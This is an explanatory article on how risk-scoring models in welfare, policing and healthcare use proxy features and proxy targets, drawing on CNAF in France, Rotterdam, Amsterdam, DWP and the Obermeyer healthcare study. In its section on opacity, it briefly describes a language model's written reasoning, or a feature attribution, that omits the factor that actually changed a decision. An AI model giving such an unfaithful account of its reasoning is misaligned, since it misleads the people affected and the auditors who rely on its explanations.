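# Hidden reasoning and proxy variables in AI used for welfare, policing and healthcare decisions

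## What a risk score is and what counts as a proxy

A risk score is a number that a model gives a person, place or case. An organisation uses it to decide whom to check, police, treat or refuse. Benefits agencies score claims for likely overpayment or fraud. Police forces score neighbourhoods for expected crime, and health systems score patients to decide who gets extra care. The model is usually a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, though some newer systems use a language model to process case notes.

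Many such models receive no information about ethnicity or sex, but they can still put an ethnic group or one sex at a disadvantage because they use other facts that correlate with ethnicity or sex. Researchers call these facts proxies. The disadvantage can last for years if decisions are opaque, meaning that affected people, staff and auditors cannot tell what drove them.

### From record to decision

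A hypothetical couple in France live with their 20-year-old daughter. The woman works a few hours a week and the man has no job. They receive about €700 a month in family benefits, including €300 in *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners. CNAF, the national family benefits agency, scores every recipient household once a month. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) sets out the current formula, so the steps are unusually easy to follow.

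The facts that go into the formula, such as whether a partner works, the age of the children and the amount of each benefit, are its features. Before anyone could weight them, CNAF had to choose a target, the outcome the model predicts. It chose an overpayment that totalled at least €600 and had run for at least six months. It also needed labels, the recorded values of the target for past cases. These came from inspectors' checks on 12,000 randomly chosen files, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. That 18% is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the target is true.

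CNAF used logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of the target by a set amount for each feature. In the version for the period before the state began pre-filling income declarations, a partner without work multiplies the odds by 1.3, a child over 19 by 1.5, a *prime d'activité* above €250 a month by 2.7, and total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month by 1.5. If every other feature is neutral, a couple with all four traits has odds 1.3 × 1.5 × 2.7 × 1.5, or about 7.9, times those of a household with none of them. If that household has a 5% chance of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 19, the couple's odds are 7.9 to 19, a chance of about 29%.

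A score has no effect until someone sets a rule for acting on it. Often the rule is a threshold above which a case gets flagged. Amsterdam tested a model on new welfare applications in 2023 and sent applicants who scored above 0.56 to an investigator, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. CNAF instead gives its inspectors a list of households in descending order of score, so the effective threshold depends on how many checks they have time for. Inspectors may depart from the list, for instance to shorten the day's drive between visits.

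Finally, an official acts. In the French case, the official carries out a check, about two-thirds of the time on paper and otherwise in person. Amsterdam's investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. But CNAF's ethics committee warned in November 2025 that a score that determines the outcome might legally count as an automated decision even if a person is involved.

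### Why agencies use scores

The simplest reason for using risk scores is that agencies cannot check everyone. CNAF's local offices pay 13.8 million households a month and have about 700 sworn inspectors to make visits. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, put the errors still uncorrected 24 months after payment at €5.1 billion. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and it used to require every claimant to attend an interview before receiving one. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, found that requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as requests in a random sample.

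Scores are also consistent, since the same facts always produce the same number, and unaided human judgement has a poor record of its own. Before Amsterdam used any model, its caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Staff at the Dutch employee insurance agency do much of their disability benefit work by hand, and *No response to hike in errors at Employee Insurance Agency* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2025) estimated that 32,770 people probably had an incorrect benefit. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) pointed out that it matters whether one compares an algorithm with real human decisions or with ideal ones.

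Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The shortage of inspectors is hard to dispute. The Dutch audit shows that manual work goes wrong, but it traced the errors to complicated rules and old IT systems, which a score would not fix. The British model's savings look small compared with the original problem. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP credits its wider set of controls with preventing considerably more fraud.

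### Two kinds of proxy

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability. CNAF left sex, nationality and home address out of its new formula for this reason. But a formula that omits these traits can still contain proxy features, which carry information about a protected characteristic. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting such features, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. A proxy does harm when it raises the score and is more common in one group, because members of that group then get higher scores on average, even those who have made no mistake.

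The British advances model shows how hard it can be to establish this from outside. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into complaints about the model and saw classified material. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor. Yet DWP's statistics show that the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, while officials refused about the same proportion of flagged requests in both groups. Other features may carry information about nationality, fraudulent requests may have been more common among those recorded as coming from non-UK nationals (DWP stresses that fraudsters misstate their circumstances), or both. An outsider cannot separate these explanations without the list of features.

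A proxy target is a measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. It can do harm even when no feature reveals anyone's group and the predictions are accurate, because the proxy can differ from the outcome it stands in for. In the best-known case, a healthcare model predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need. In a newer example from child welfare, *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each of 37,201 case notes on 583 families was in line with the agency's goals for the family. It defined a family's "risk" as the share of notes that were not. A parent who misses appointments because of night shifts could score high on this measure even if the child is in no danger.

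The French target involves a similar choice. CNAF says its checks exist to get payments right, and a quarter of the money they corrected in 2024 was owed to claimants. But the target counts only overpayments, so being underpaid does not move a household up the list. CNAF defends this on the grounds that only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. That is a reasonable defence, though the choice leaves some underpaid households to find the error themselves.

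### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A formula with a multiplier for ethnicity would be an obvious example.

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group, unless the organisation can show that the rule has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that intent is irrelevant. The nearest US term is disparate impact.

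Proxy features mostly raise concerns about indirect discrimination, although *Now You See Me Now You Don't* notes that using a feature is arguably disparate treatment when it carries the same information as the protected trait. Protected traits also vary by country. French law lists 26, including place of residence and economic vulnerability, while Britain's Equality Act lists nine. DWP treats nationality as outside those nine, even though the Act defines race to include it.

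### Counting wrong flags

To show that a score disadvantages a group, someone has to count its mistakes, and there are several ways of doing so. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of Amsterdam's model, broken down by nationality. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, they come to this:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
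| Flagged, but nothing wrong | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and nothing wrong | 226 | 393 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong who were flagged. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 177 ÷ (177 + 226), or 44%. The false positive share is the share of everyone in the group who had nothing wrong but were flagged, 177 ÷ 1,000, or 18%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who had nothing wrong, 177 ÷ (354 + 177), or 33%.

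For Dutch applicants, the same calculations give 26%, 14% and 40%. Non-Dutch applicants with clean files were therefore far more likely to be flagged, while flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The two groups also had different base rates, about 60% and 47%, so no adjustment could equalise all the measures at once for a model that makes mistakes. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it considered a needless investigation a harm that the groups should bear evenly.

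All of these figures depend on caseworkers' opinions, because staff applied the label "worth investigating", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The training data were also unusual, because more than half of the cases carried that label, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of recipients.

A rougher version of the same calculation is possible with the British numbers. If flags on non-UK nationals are right about as often as flags on UK nationals, and there are 2.27 times as many of them per request, then non-UK nationals must also be wrongly flagged at least about twice as often. The false discovery rate can therefore be equal across the two groups while the false positive share is unequal. The false positive rate remains unknown, because calculating it also requires a count of the honest requests that the model did not flag.

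### Three sources of opacity

Secrecy is the simplest way a model's reasoning can be hidden. In the UK government's public register of algorithms, the entry for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* lists the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent, but describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics". It withholds the model's architecture and the data behind it under an exemption for preventing and detecting crime. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields and reported the department's view that the details could help fraudsters. That concern is plausible, but withholding the details also stops outsiders from checking the model for proxies.

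Official answers can be narrow, too. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, with results by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no breakdown and said the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording does not rule out the advances model, which refers requests to staff for review. Nor does it rule out a newer use of AI, picking existing claims for review, which IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported in November was being trialled.

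One part of DWP's secrecy may help claimants, because officials cannot simply defer to a score they don't know about. The official who reviews a request sees no score and does not know that the model sent it, and some of the requests under review are controls.

Complexity can also make a score hard to understand, even when its formula is published. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the sum for the French couple, but many other models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by hand. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that even the people who built a system may not know how it will behave on new data. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net quotes a local benefits director who defended an earlier French score as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". Simple tools can be just as opaque if agencies keep them hidden. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities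 scored benefit recipients with what was essentially a spreadsheet, and journalists had to reconstruct its calculations for Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

The remaining source is an explanation that does not match the model. A faithful explanation identifies what changed the decision. Agencies may rely instead on feature attribution, a method that divides a score among its features, or on a language model's written reasoning, the steps it produces before its answer. Either can sound convincing but omit the factor that changed the decision. If a letter told the French couple that irregular earnings had prompted their check, when the main reason was the size of their benefits, they would gather payslips to contest the wrong point.

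A correct account of a formula can still mislead people about who gets checked. In the random sample for the French model, 29% of households receiving more than €525 a month in family allowances, an amount typical of large families, had a large overpayment, against 19% of households with no family allowances. Yet the model multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 0.8 for households above €525, from which a parent could reasonably conclude that large families face fewer checks. The multiplier compares households that are alike in every other feature, and large families tend to differ in several, starting with the total they receive.

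## How neutral inputs stand in for protected characteristics

The usual first step against discrimination is to delete the field that records the protected characteristic, as CNAF did with sex and nationality. The remaining features can still act as proxies, even if nobody intends it, because the fitting procedure gives them extra weight whenever this improves the predictions.

### A city with 1,000 claimants

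Suppose a city has 1,000 benefit claimants, 200 of them migrants. On a language test, 70% of the migrants and 10% of the other 800 get a weak score. Past investigators recorded violations for 30% of migrants and 15% of the others. Within each group, they recorded violations just as often for claimants with weak scores as for the rest.

| | Migrants | Others | Recorded violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
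| Weak language score | 140 | 80 | 42 + 12 = 54 | 54 ÷ 220 = 24.5% |
| Strong language score | 60 | 720 | 18 + 108 = 126 | 126 ÷ 780 = 16.2% |

The city deletes migrant status and fits a model on language alone. The model estimates a risk of 24.5% for weak speakers and 16.2% for strong ones. If the city investigates everyone with a weak language score, it investigates 70% of migrants and 10% of non-migrants.

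In this city, language skill predicts violations only because 64% of weak speakers are migrants, compared with 8% of strong speakers. A model given both fields would have put all its weight on migrant status, so this one penalizes weak speakers because the city deleted that field.

Removing migrant status from the model does change who gets investigated. With it included, a threshold between 15% and 30% would flag every migrant and nobody else. Without it, 60 fluent migrants are no longer flagged, but 80 other people are, because the model gives them a risk of 24.5% when their group's rate is 15%. Migrants still fare much worse. The city flags 98 of the 140 migrants with clean files, a false positive rate of 70%, compared with 68 of the 680 other people with clean files, or 10%.

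An agency that looks only at its hit rate would see nothing wrong, because investigating the 220 weak speakers turns up 54 violations, while investigating 220 claimants picked at random would turn up about 40. The initial 30% figure may also partly reflect how closely past investigators looked at migrants, which the model cannot detect.

### The mechanism as a regression

Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. Let G be 1 for a migrant and 0 for anyone else, and let X be 1 for a weak language score and 0 for a strong one. Suppose the rate of recorded violations is

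a + b·G + c·X

Here b is the gap between migrants and others who speak equally well, and c is the gap between weak and strong speakers within the same group. If the city leaves out G and fits the model on X alone, the weight on X becomes

c + b·δ

where δ is the share of migrants among weak speakers minus their share among strong speakers. In the example c is 0, b is 0.15 and δ is 0.636 − 0.077 = 0.559. The weight on language is therefore 0.15 × 0.559, or 8.4 percentage points, which is the gap between 24.5% and 16.2% before rounding.

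Some weight always moves unless b is zero, meaning group membership predicts nothing, or δ is zero, meaning language carries no information about the group. With many features, the deleted field's weight spreads across them, and more of it goes to those that add the most information about group membership once the others are known. The exact split above holds for linear models. Logistic regressions and decision trees show the same tendency, but without such a simple formula.

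Arguments about proxies are hard to settle because anyone who inspects the finished model sees only the sum of c and b·δ. Weak language skills might themselves cause mistakes on complicated forms, in which case c would be above zero. But separating c from b·δ takes data on G, which the agency deleted or never collected.

### Simple and complex proxies

In the example, language is a simple proxy, meaning a single feature that works on its own. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal much more together than any one does alone.

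Suppose the city also records where people live, and that 70% of migrants but only 10% of the others live in one district, however well they speak the language. Of the 106 weak speakers in that district, 98 are migrants, or 92%. A model that uses both features learns a rate of 28.9% for these people and 15.4% for strong speakers who live elsewhere. The gap between these extremes is now 13.5 points, close to the 15 points that migrant status itself would have produced. If someone recognizes language as a proxy and removes it, the model still learns a gap of 8.4 points between people who live in the district and people who don't.

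Medical images are an extreme case because their features are thousands of pixels, none meaningful on its own. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers looked for a simple proxy but did not find one; body-mass index scored only 0.55 and breast density 0.61. The networks could still predict race after heavy filtering had removed much of the visible detail.

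Even if a network can recover race from X-rays, a diagnostic model may not use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a common test for such use, which retrains the last layer of a disease-detection network to predict race. They concluded that success on this test cannot settle whether the disease predictions depend on race. They also found that some differences in error rates between groups disappeared once they corrected for differences in the make-up of the test data, such as how common each disease was.

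*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found stronger signs that models use demographic information. Across X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Removing it closed the gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. It seems that diagnostic models sometimes use race as a shortcut, and that finding that a model encodes race is a reason to investigate but not proof of harm.

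### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

The Dutch city of Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. Between 2017 and 2021, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, it ranked them using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture. Officials referred people in the top tenth for investigation, on average about 1,000 a year. Some had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. For people the model had flagged, small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and, in some cases, the loss of the benefit.

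The model used 315 features and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions in a row, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value at the end of each path. The trees were built one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. To score a person, the model added up the values from all the trees and scaled the total to between 0 and 1. Because a path combines several answers, trees are well suited to picking out groups that no single feature identifies.

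The features included age and sex, which Dutch law allowed the city to use to look for welfare fraud, so part of the model's treatment of women did not depend on proxies. The journalists found no direct measure of ethnicity, but about 20 features covered which of 265 languages a person spoke, how good their Dutch was, and whether they had passed the Dutch test that recipients must take. Others recorded district, housemates and length of time at an address. The model also used caseworkers' opinions, including comments on physical appearance.

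Despite this detail, the model predicted poorly. The city's evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, often unintentionally. If the city's figure refers to the share of flagged people who had broken a rule, that share would be about 32%, and about two-thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure, but the performance curve she was reading was close to the line for random selection.

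#### How journalists obtained the model

Most agencies refused to share anything comparable. For Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. It also sent the list of features, its performance evaluations and the handbook its data scientists used. The city released the trained model, which can calculate scores for new cases, when it faced possible court action.

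Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It instead sent a web file with charts of each feature, and the file's source code contained real rows of data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and later asked Lighthouse Reports to delete the rows. After taking legal advice, the newsroom decided to keep them until publication. The effort took nearly two years, and the most useful comparisons depended on the rows the city had released by mistake.

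#### What the tests found

The journalists compared how often the model flagged real groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also copied the dataset, changed one trait for everyone in it, and scored everyone again.

In a test, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everybody's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Failing to pass the language requirement raised the chance of a flag by more than half, compared with having passed it 720 days earlier. But the pattern varied across minorities. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented among the high scores. People whose language Rotterdam had coded as "0" were over-represented, and the city could not explain what the code meant.

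The results for parents show that deleting a field may achieve little. In the real data, parents appeared in the high-risk group at 1.7 times the rate expected from their numbers. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure was 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came through other features associated with having children, such as having been in a relationship, and would have remained if the city had removed the parenthood field.

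With sex, the other features narrowed the gap. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other characteristics of the women in the data, perhaps better Dutch, lowered their scores.

Some proxies would have been hard to guess. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments in fields such as "attitude" for people who spoke little Dutch, and a missing comment slightly raised the score of a typical young migrant worker. People who had not passed the language test also tended to get pessimistic estimates of how soon they would find work. A reviewer removing the obvious proxies from the 315 features would probably have kept both the comment fields and the work estimates.

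Changing several traits together had a much larger effect. The journalists made two copies of the data. In one, they turned everyone into a migrant mother with the language, housing and money problems that their interviews suggested. In the other, they turned everyone into a Dutch man who was single and had the opposite traits. The model flagged the migrant mothers more than five times as often as the Dutch men.

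These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong about them, because Lighthouse Reports never received the labels and so could not check whether migrants or mothers had broken more rules. Some of the invented people may also have had unlikely combinations of traits, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. A rerun on artificial data gave mostly similar results, though in that run men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged overall.

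The training data gave independent reasons to distrust the patterns, too. The city had trained the model partly on people chosen through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the training cases were labelled as violations, compared with 21% of the random sample. The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age was by far the most important feature and being young raised a person's score.

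Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had changed the selection of features four times before withdrawing the model in 2021, because its own tests kept showing bias that it could not remove. After criticism, it concluded that the Dutch-language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had taken a firmer position, treating selection by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

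Other countries have used similar systems. In Sweden, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners reported in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model for checking temporary parental benefits disproportionately flagged women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds. In Denmark, according to Lighthouse Reports, the benefits agency has scored people on data including their children's travel history and automated guesses about who their sexual partners are.

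### France's published formula

CNAF's current model avoids several of Rotterdam's faults. It is a logistic regression with few features, and its labels come from randomly chosen households, so the choice of whom to check could not distort them. The model leaves out records of past checks and disputes, and CNAF will keep the formula fixed for several years instead of updating it with each new round of results. If scores still differ between groups, a badly chosen sample is unlikely to be the reason.

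#### Which features stayed in

CNAF allowed a sensitive feature to stay only if benefit law explained its link with overpayments. Sex failed this test because no benefit depends on the claimant's sex, and address failed for a similar reason. The age of children passed because a child counts as a dependant only while earning less than 55% of the minimum wage, and several benefits end at particular ages. The agency tried cut-offs at 18, 19 and 20. All three predicted overpayments, and it kept 19 because that cut-off correlated most strongly with them.

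CNAF also filtered inputs on grounds other than the rule. Nationality could have passed the rule, because foreign nationals face special eligibility conditions that CNAF acknowledges can lead to overpayments, but the agency removed it as too sensitive. Disability benefits passed but dropped out later because they did not add enough to the predictions. CNAF also excluded data on behaviour, such as how often people phone or log in to their accounts, except for whether they correct income figures pre-filled by the state.

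Two formulas remain. One has 17 features and covers the months before the state began pre-filling income declarations. The other has 11 features and covers the months since. A household's score combines the two according to how much of the past 24 months each covers, and by March 2027 only the newer formula will count.

#### Two households compared

Consider two hypothetical households under the newer formula. A lone mother has short spells of work, earns on average less than 0.4 times the minimum wage, and has twice moved on or off RSA, the French minimum-income benefit, in two years. A couple with two jobs earns more than twice the minimum wage and receives only a small family allowance. The multipliers that CNAF has published for them are as follows, with 1 for every feature not shown:

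| Feature | Lone mother | Two-earner couple |
|---|---|---|
| Work situation of the adults | 1 | 0.8 |
| Income compared with the minimum wage | 1 | 0.4 |
| *Prime d'activité* (mother: above €250 a month; couple: none) | 2.6 | 1 |
| All benefits (mother: €200 to €1,400 a month; couple: under €200) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Changes in RSA entitlement (mother: two; couple: none) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Product | 8.4 | 0.32 |

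The mother's odds of a large overpayment are about 26 times the couple's. If a household whose multipliers were all 1 had a 5% chance of one, the mother's chance would be about 31% and the couple's under 2%.

The formula can raise women's scores without any information on sex, because most lone parents are women and the formula can disadvantage lone parents indirectly. It has no penalty for being a lone parent, and lone parents get a multiplier of 1 for work situation whether or not they have a job. But only couples in which both partners work get the discounted multiplier of 0.8, and low-paid lone parents are likely to share the features that raise the mother's score.

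The two formulas also give a rough real-world example of weight moving between features. The newer one drops the feature for the activities of the household's children, such as studying, and the multiplier for having a child over 19 rises from 1.5 to 2.1. It also drops the amounts of RSA and of two family benefits. The multiplier for total benefits above €1,400 a month rises from 1.9 to 2.9, and the one for repeated changes in RSA entitlement rises from 1.3 to 1.8. The omitted-variable formula would predict these increases, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because pre-filled declarations also changed which errors people make.

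#### Who gets the highest scores

CNAF's statistics department studied which households fall in the top 5% of scores. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief filed in January 2026 in a lawsuit against the model, lists the groups over-represented there: lone parents, particularly lone mothers; households receiving an allowance for a disabled child; couples with at least one foreign partner; and households where the claimant or partner comes from outside the EU. The formula does not include sex, nationality or disability, but groups defined by each of them are still over-represented among the highest scores.

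CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant, according to the brief. The claimants reply that the study covered all recipients in 2024, which rules out sampling error. They also argue that the top 5% is the right group to examine, since checks prompted by the score reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021. Minutes of CNAF's ethics committee support this second point, as they show that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1% and far fewer below it.

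The claimants have the stronger argument, but over-representation alone doesn't explain why these groups score highly. They may have more large overpayments, as one would expect of households with small, irregular incomes and several benefits. Each group's false positive rate also matters, and CNAF could estimate it from its random sample because that sample includes people whom nobody suspected. CNAF says it will monitor over-representation by sex, nationality, disability and other traits in the checks its inspectors carry out.

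### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations took the model to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024) opened the case, no. 498440. The groups had asked CNAF to abandon the score, and they want the court to annul the refusal they inferred from the agency's silence. They first challenged the 2018 model, whose formula CNAF had kept secret. After the agency published the new model in January 2026, they asked the court to strike that down too if the original claim fails.

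The claim of indirect discrimination rests on the groups in the top 5%. La Quadrature du Net also alleges direct discrimination. It argues that if a feature corresponds to a trait protected in French law and its multiplier is above 1, the formula treats people worse because of that trait. French law protects family situation and economic vulnerability, so its brief lists the multipliers for an out-of-work partner, a child over 19 and *prime d'activité* among the violations. In an earlier brief, La Quadrature du Net argued that targeting lone-parent families amounts to direct discrimination by sex.

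CNAF answers that the law permits such criteria when they serve a legitimate aim and are necessary and appropriate. It says that its aim is correct payment and that it has so few inspectors that it must target checks in some way. The agency concedes that several features reflect economic situation, but considers this unavoidable because most of the benefits depend on income. It also reviewed the feature for the adults' work situation at the request of an ethics committee member, and found no direct discrimination by family type.

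Much of the dispute is about the defence that benefit rules explain the use of each sensitive feature. La Quadrature du Net objects that this defence confuses two uses of the same fact. An agency must know a family's situation to work out what the family is owed, and nobody is worse off for that. But using the same fact to decide whom to investigate places a burden on the people selected.

The defence also has a statistical weakness. A good reason why having children over 19 leads to overpayments shows that the feature has some effect of its own, which is c in the formula above. But part of the multiplier could still come from a deleted trait such as nationality. CNAF holds nationality data, so it could fit the formula with and without that field and see how much the other multipliers change.

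Some of the explanations also have little to do with benefit rules. CNAF says that receiving more than €200 a month raises the risk "mechanically", because a larger benefit makes it easier for an error to reach the €600 that defines the target. That is true, but it follows from the agency's choice of a fixed amount. A target set as a percentage of the household's benefits would presumably have given this feature less weight.

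CNAF also argues that the alternatives would not be kinder to the poor. It says households with no income would face more checks if it picked files at random or started with the largest payments. These households make fewer mistakes than those with low and changing incomes, because they have less to declare. This fits the published figures, in which 15% of households with no income had a large overpayment, compared with 26% of those earning less than 0.4 times the minimum wage. The difference helps CNAF answer the charge that it simply targets the poorest, but it also means that the burden falls on people in low-paid, unstable work. La Quadrature du Net quotes CNAF's statement to the court that the model concentrates on low-income households by design, and treats it as an admission.

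The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that the ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination in the algorithm, and the claimants add in their January brief that the ombudsman saw no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation of protected groups. Both accounts of the opinion come from the claimants, but an independent public body has sided with them on the central question, which makes CNAF's position harder to defend.

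By January 2026, ten more organisations had joined, including the trade union confederation CGT and the European network EDRi. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would bind courts in every member state. The Conseil d'État had not ruled as of 20 January. It had told the parties that written arguments would close at the end of January, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring.

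## When a convenient measure replaces the thing that matters

The dispute over CNAF's formula is mostly about its features. A badly chosen target can do as much harm, and changing the features does little to fix it. Agencies and hospitals often have no record of the outcome they care about, so they train their models on a proxy target they already record. Police forces, for instance, have data on arrests but not on crimes. Critics of child-protection scores, such as the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ask whether the scores identify children in danger or just families with more contact with social services. American healthcare models usually use spending as the proxy target.

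### Two patients and one place

Suppose a hospital has one place left in a programme that gives very ill patients extra nursing support, and it offers the place to whichever patient will cost more next year. One of the two candidates is sicker, but she works shifts and lives far from a clinic, so she gets only half the care she needs.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of all the care she needs | $15,000 | $20,000 |
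| Share of that care she gets | 80% | 50% |
| Cost the model predicts | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $10,000 |

The model predicts both women's bills to the dollar, and the healthier woman gets the place. A model is calibrated if the average outcome among people with a given score matches that score. This one is perfectly calibrated, so more data or a better algorithm would not change the ranking.

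A patient's cost is n × a, where n is her need and a is the share of it that turns into care. A patient with a need of 20 who gets 50% of the care she needs costs 10, while a patient with a need of 15 who gets 80% costs 12, so the sicker patient ranks lower. This happens whenever the ratio of the sicker patient's access to the other patient's (here 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63) is smaller than the ratio of the other patient's need to hers (15 ÷ 20, or 0.75). If two patients have the same predicted cost, the one with worse access must be sicker. A patient who gets half of the care she needs has 1.6 times the need of a patient with the same score who gets 80%.

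### The care programme

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a commercial model that hospitals across the US were using to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

The researchers used 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. By linking the scores to medical records, the researchers could compare patients' predicted costs with their actual health.

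At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but the laboratory results showed the same disparity. At a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether costs matched the predictions, and they did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The second is whether Black patients were under-represented among those selected. They made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, a share that was too low only in relation to how ill they were.

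### Why equal illness led to unequal spending

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues controlled for the specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. This pattern seems to fit delayed care better than a lower need for care.

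Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest two other explanations. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or child care, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race may also affect what happens in the consulting room. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The researchers could not tell from the hospital's data how much each factor contributed. In the wider US population, where insurance varies, *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that income and access to insurance were central to racial gaps in spending.

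### What happened with a different target

Using a simulation, the researchers estimated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the problem's size than as a forecast of what a new model would do.

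A second experiment gives a more realistic idea. The researchers trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the target. This table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
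| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The share started at 14.1% rather than 17.7% because the new cost model used the hospital's own data, while the commercial one used national data. The switch would make a hospital worse at finding expensive patients. But these programmes save money chiefly by preventing emergencies, and the illness model predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model. The avoidable-cost model predicted them better than either, and still selected 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

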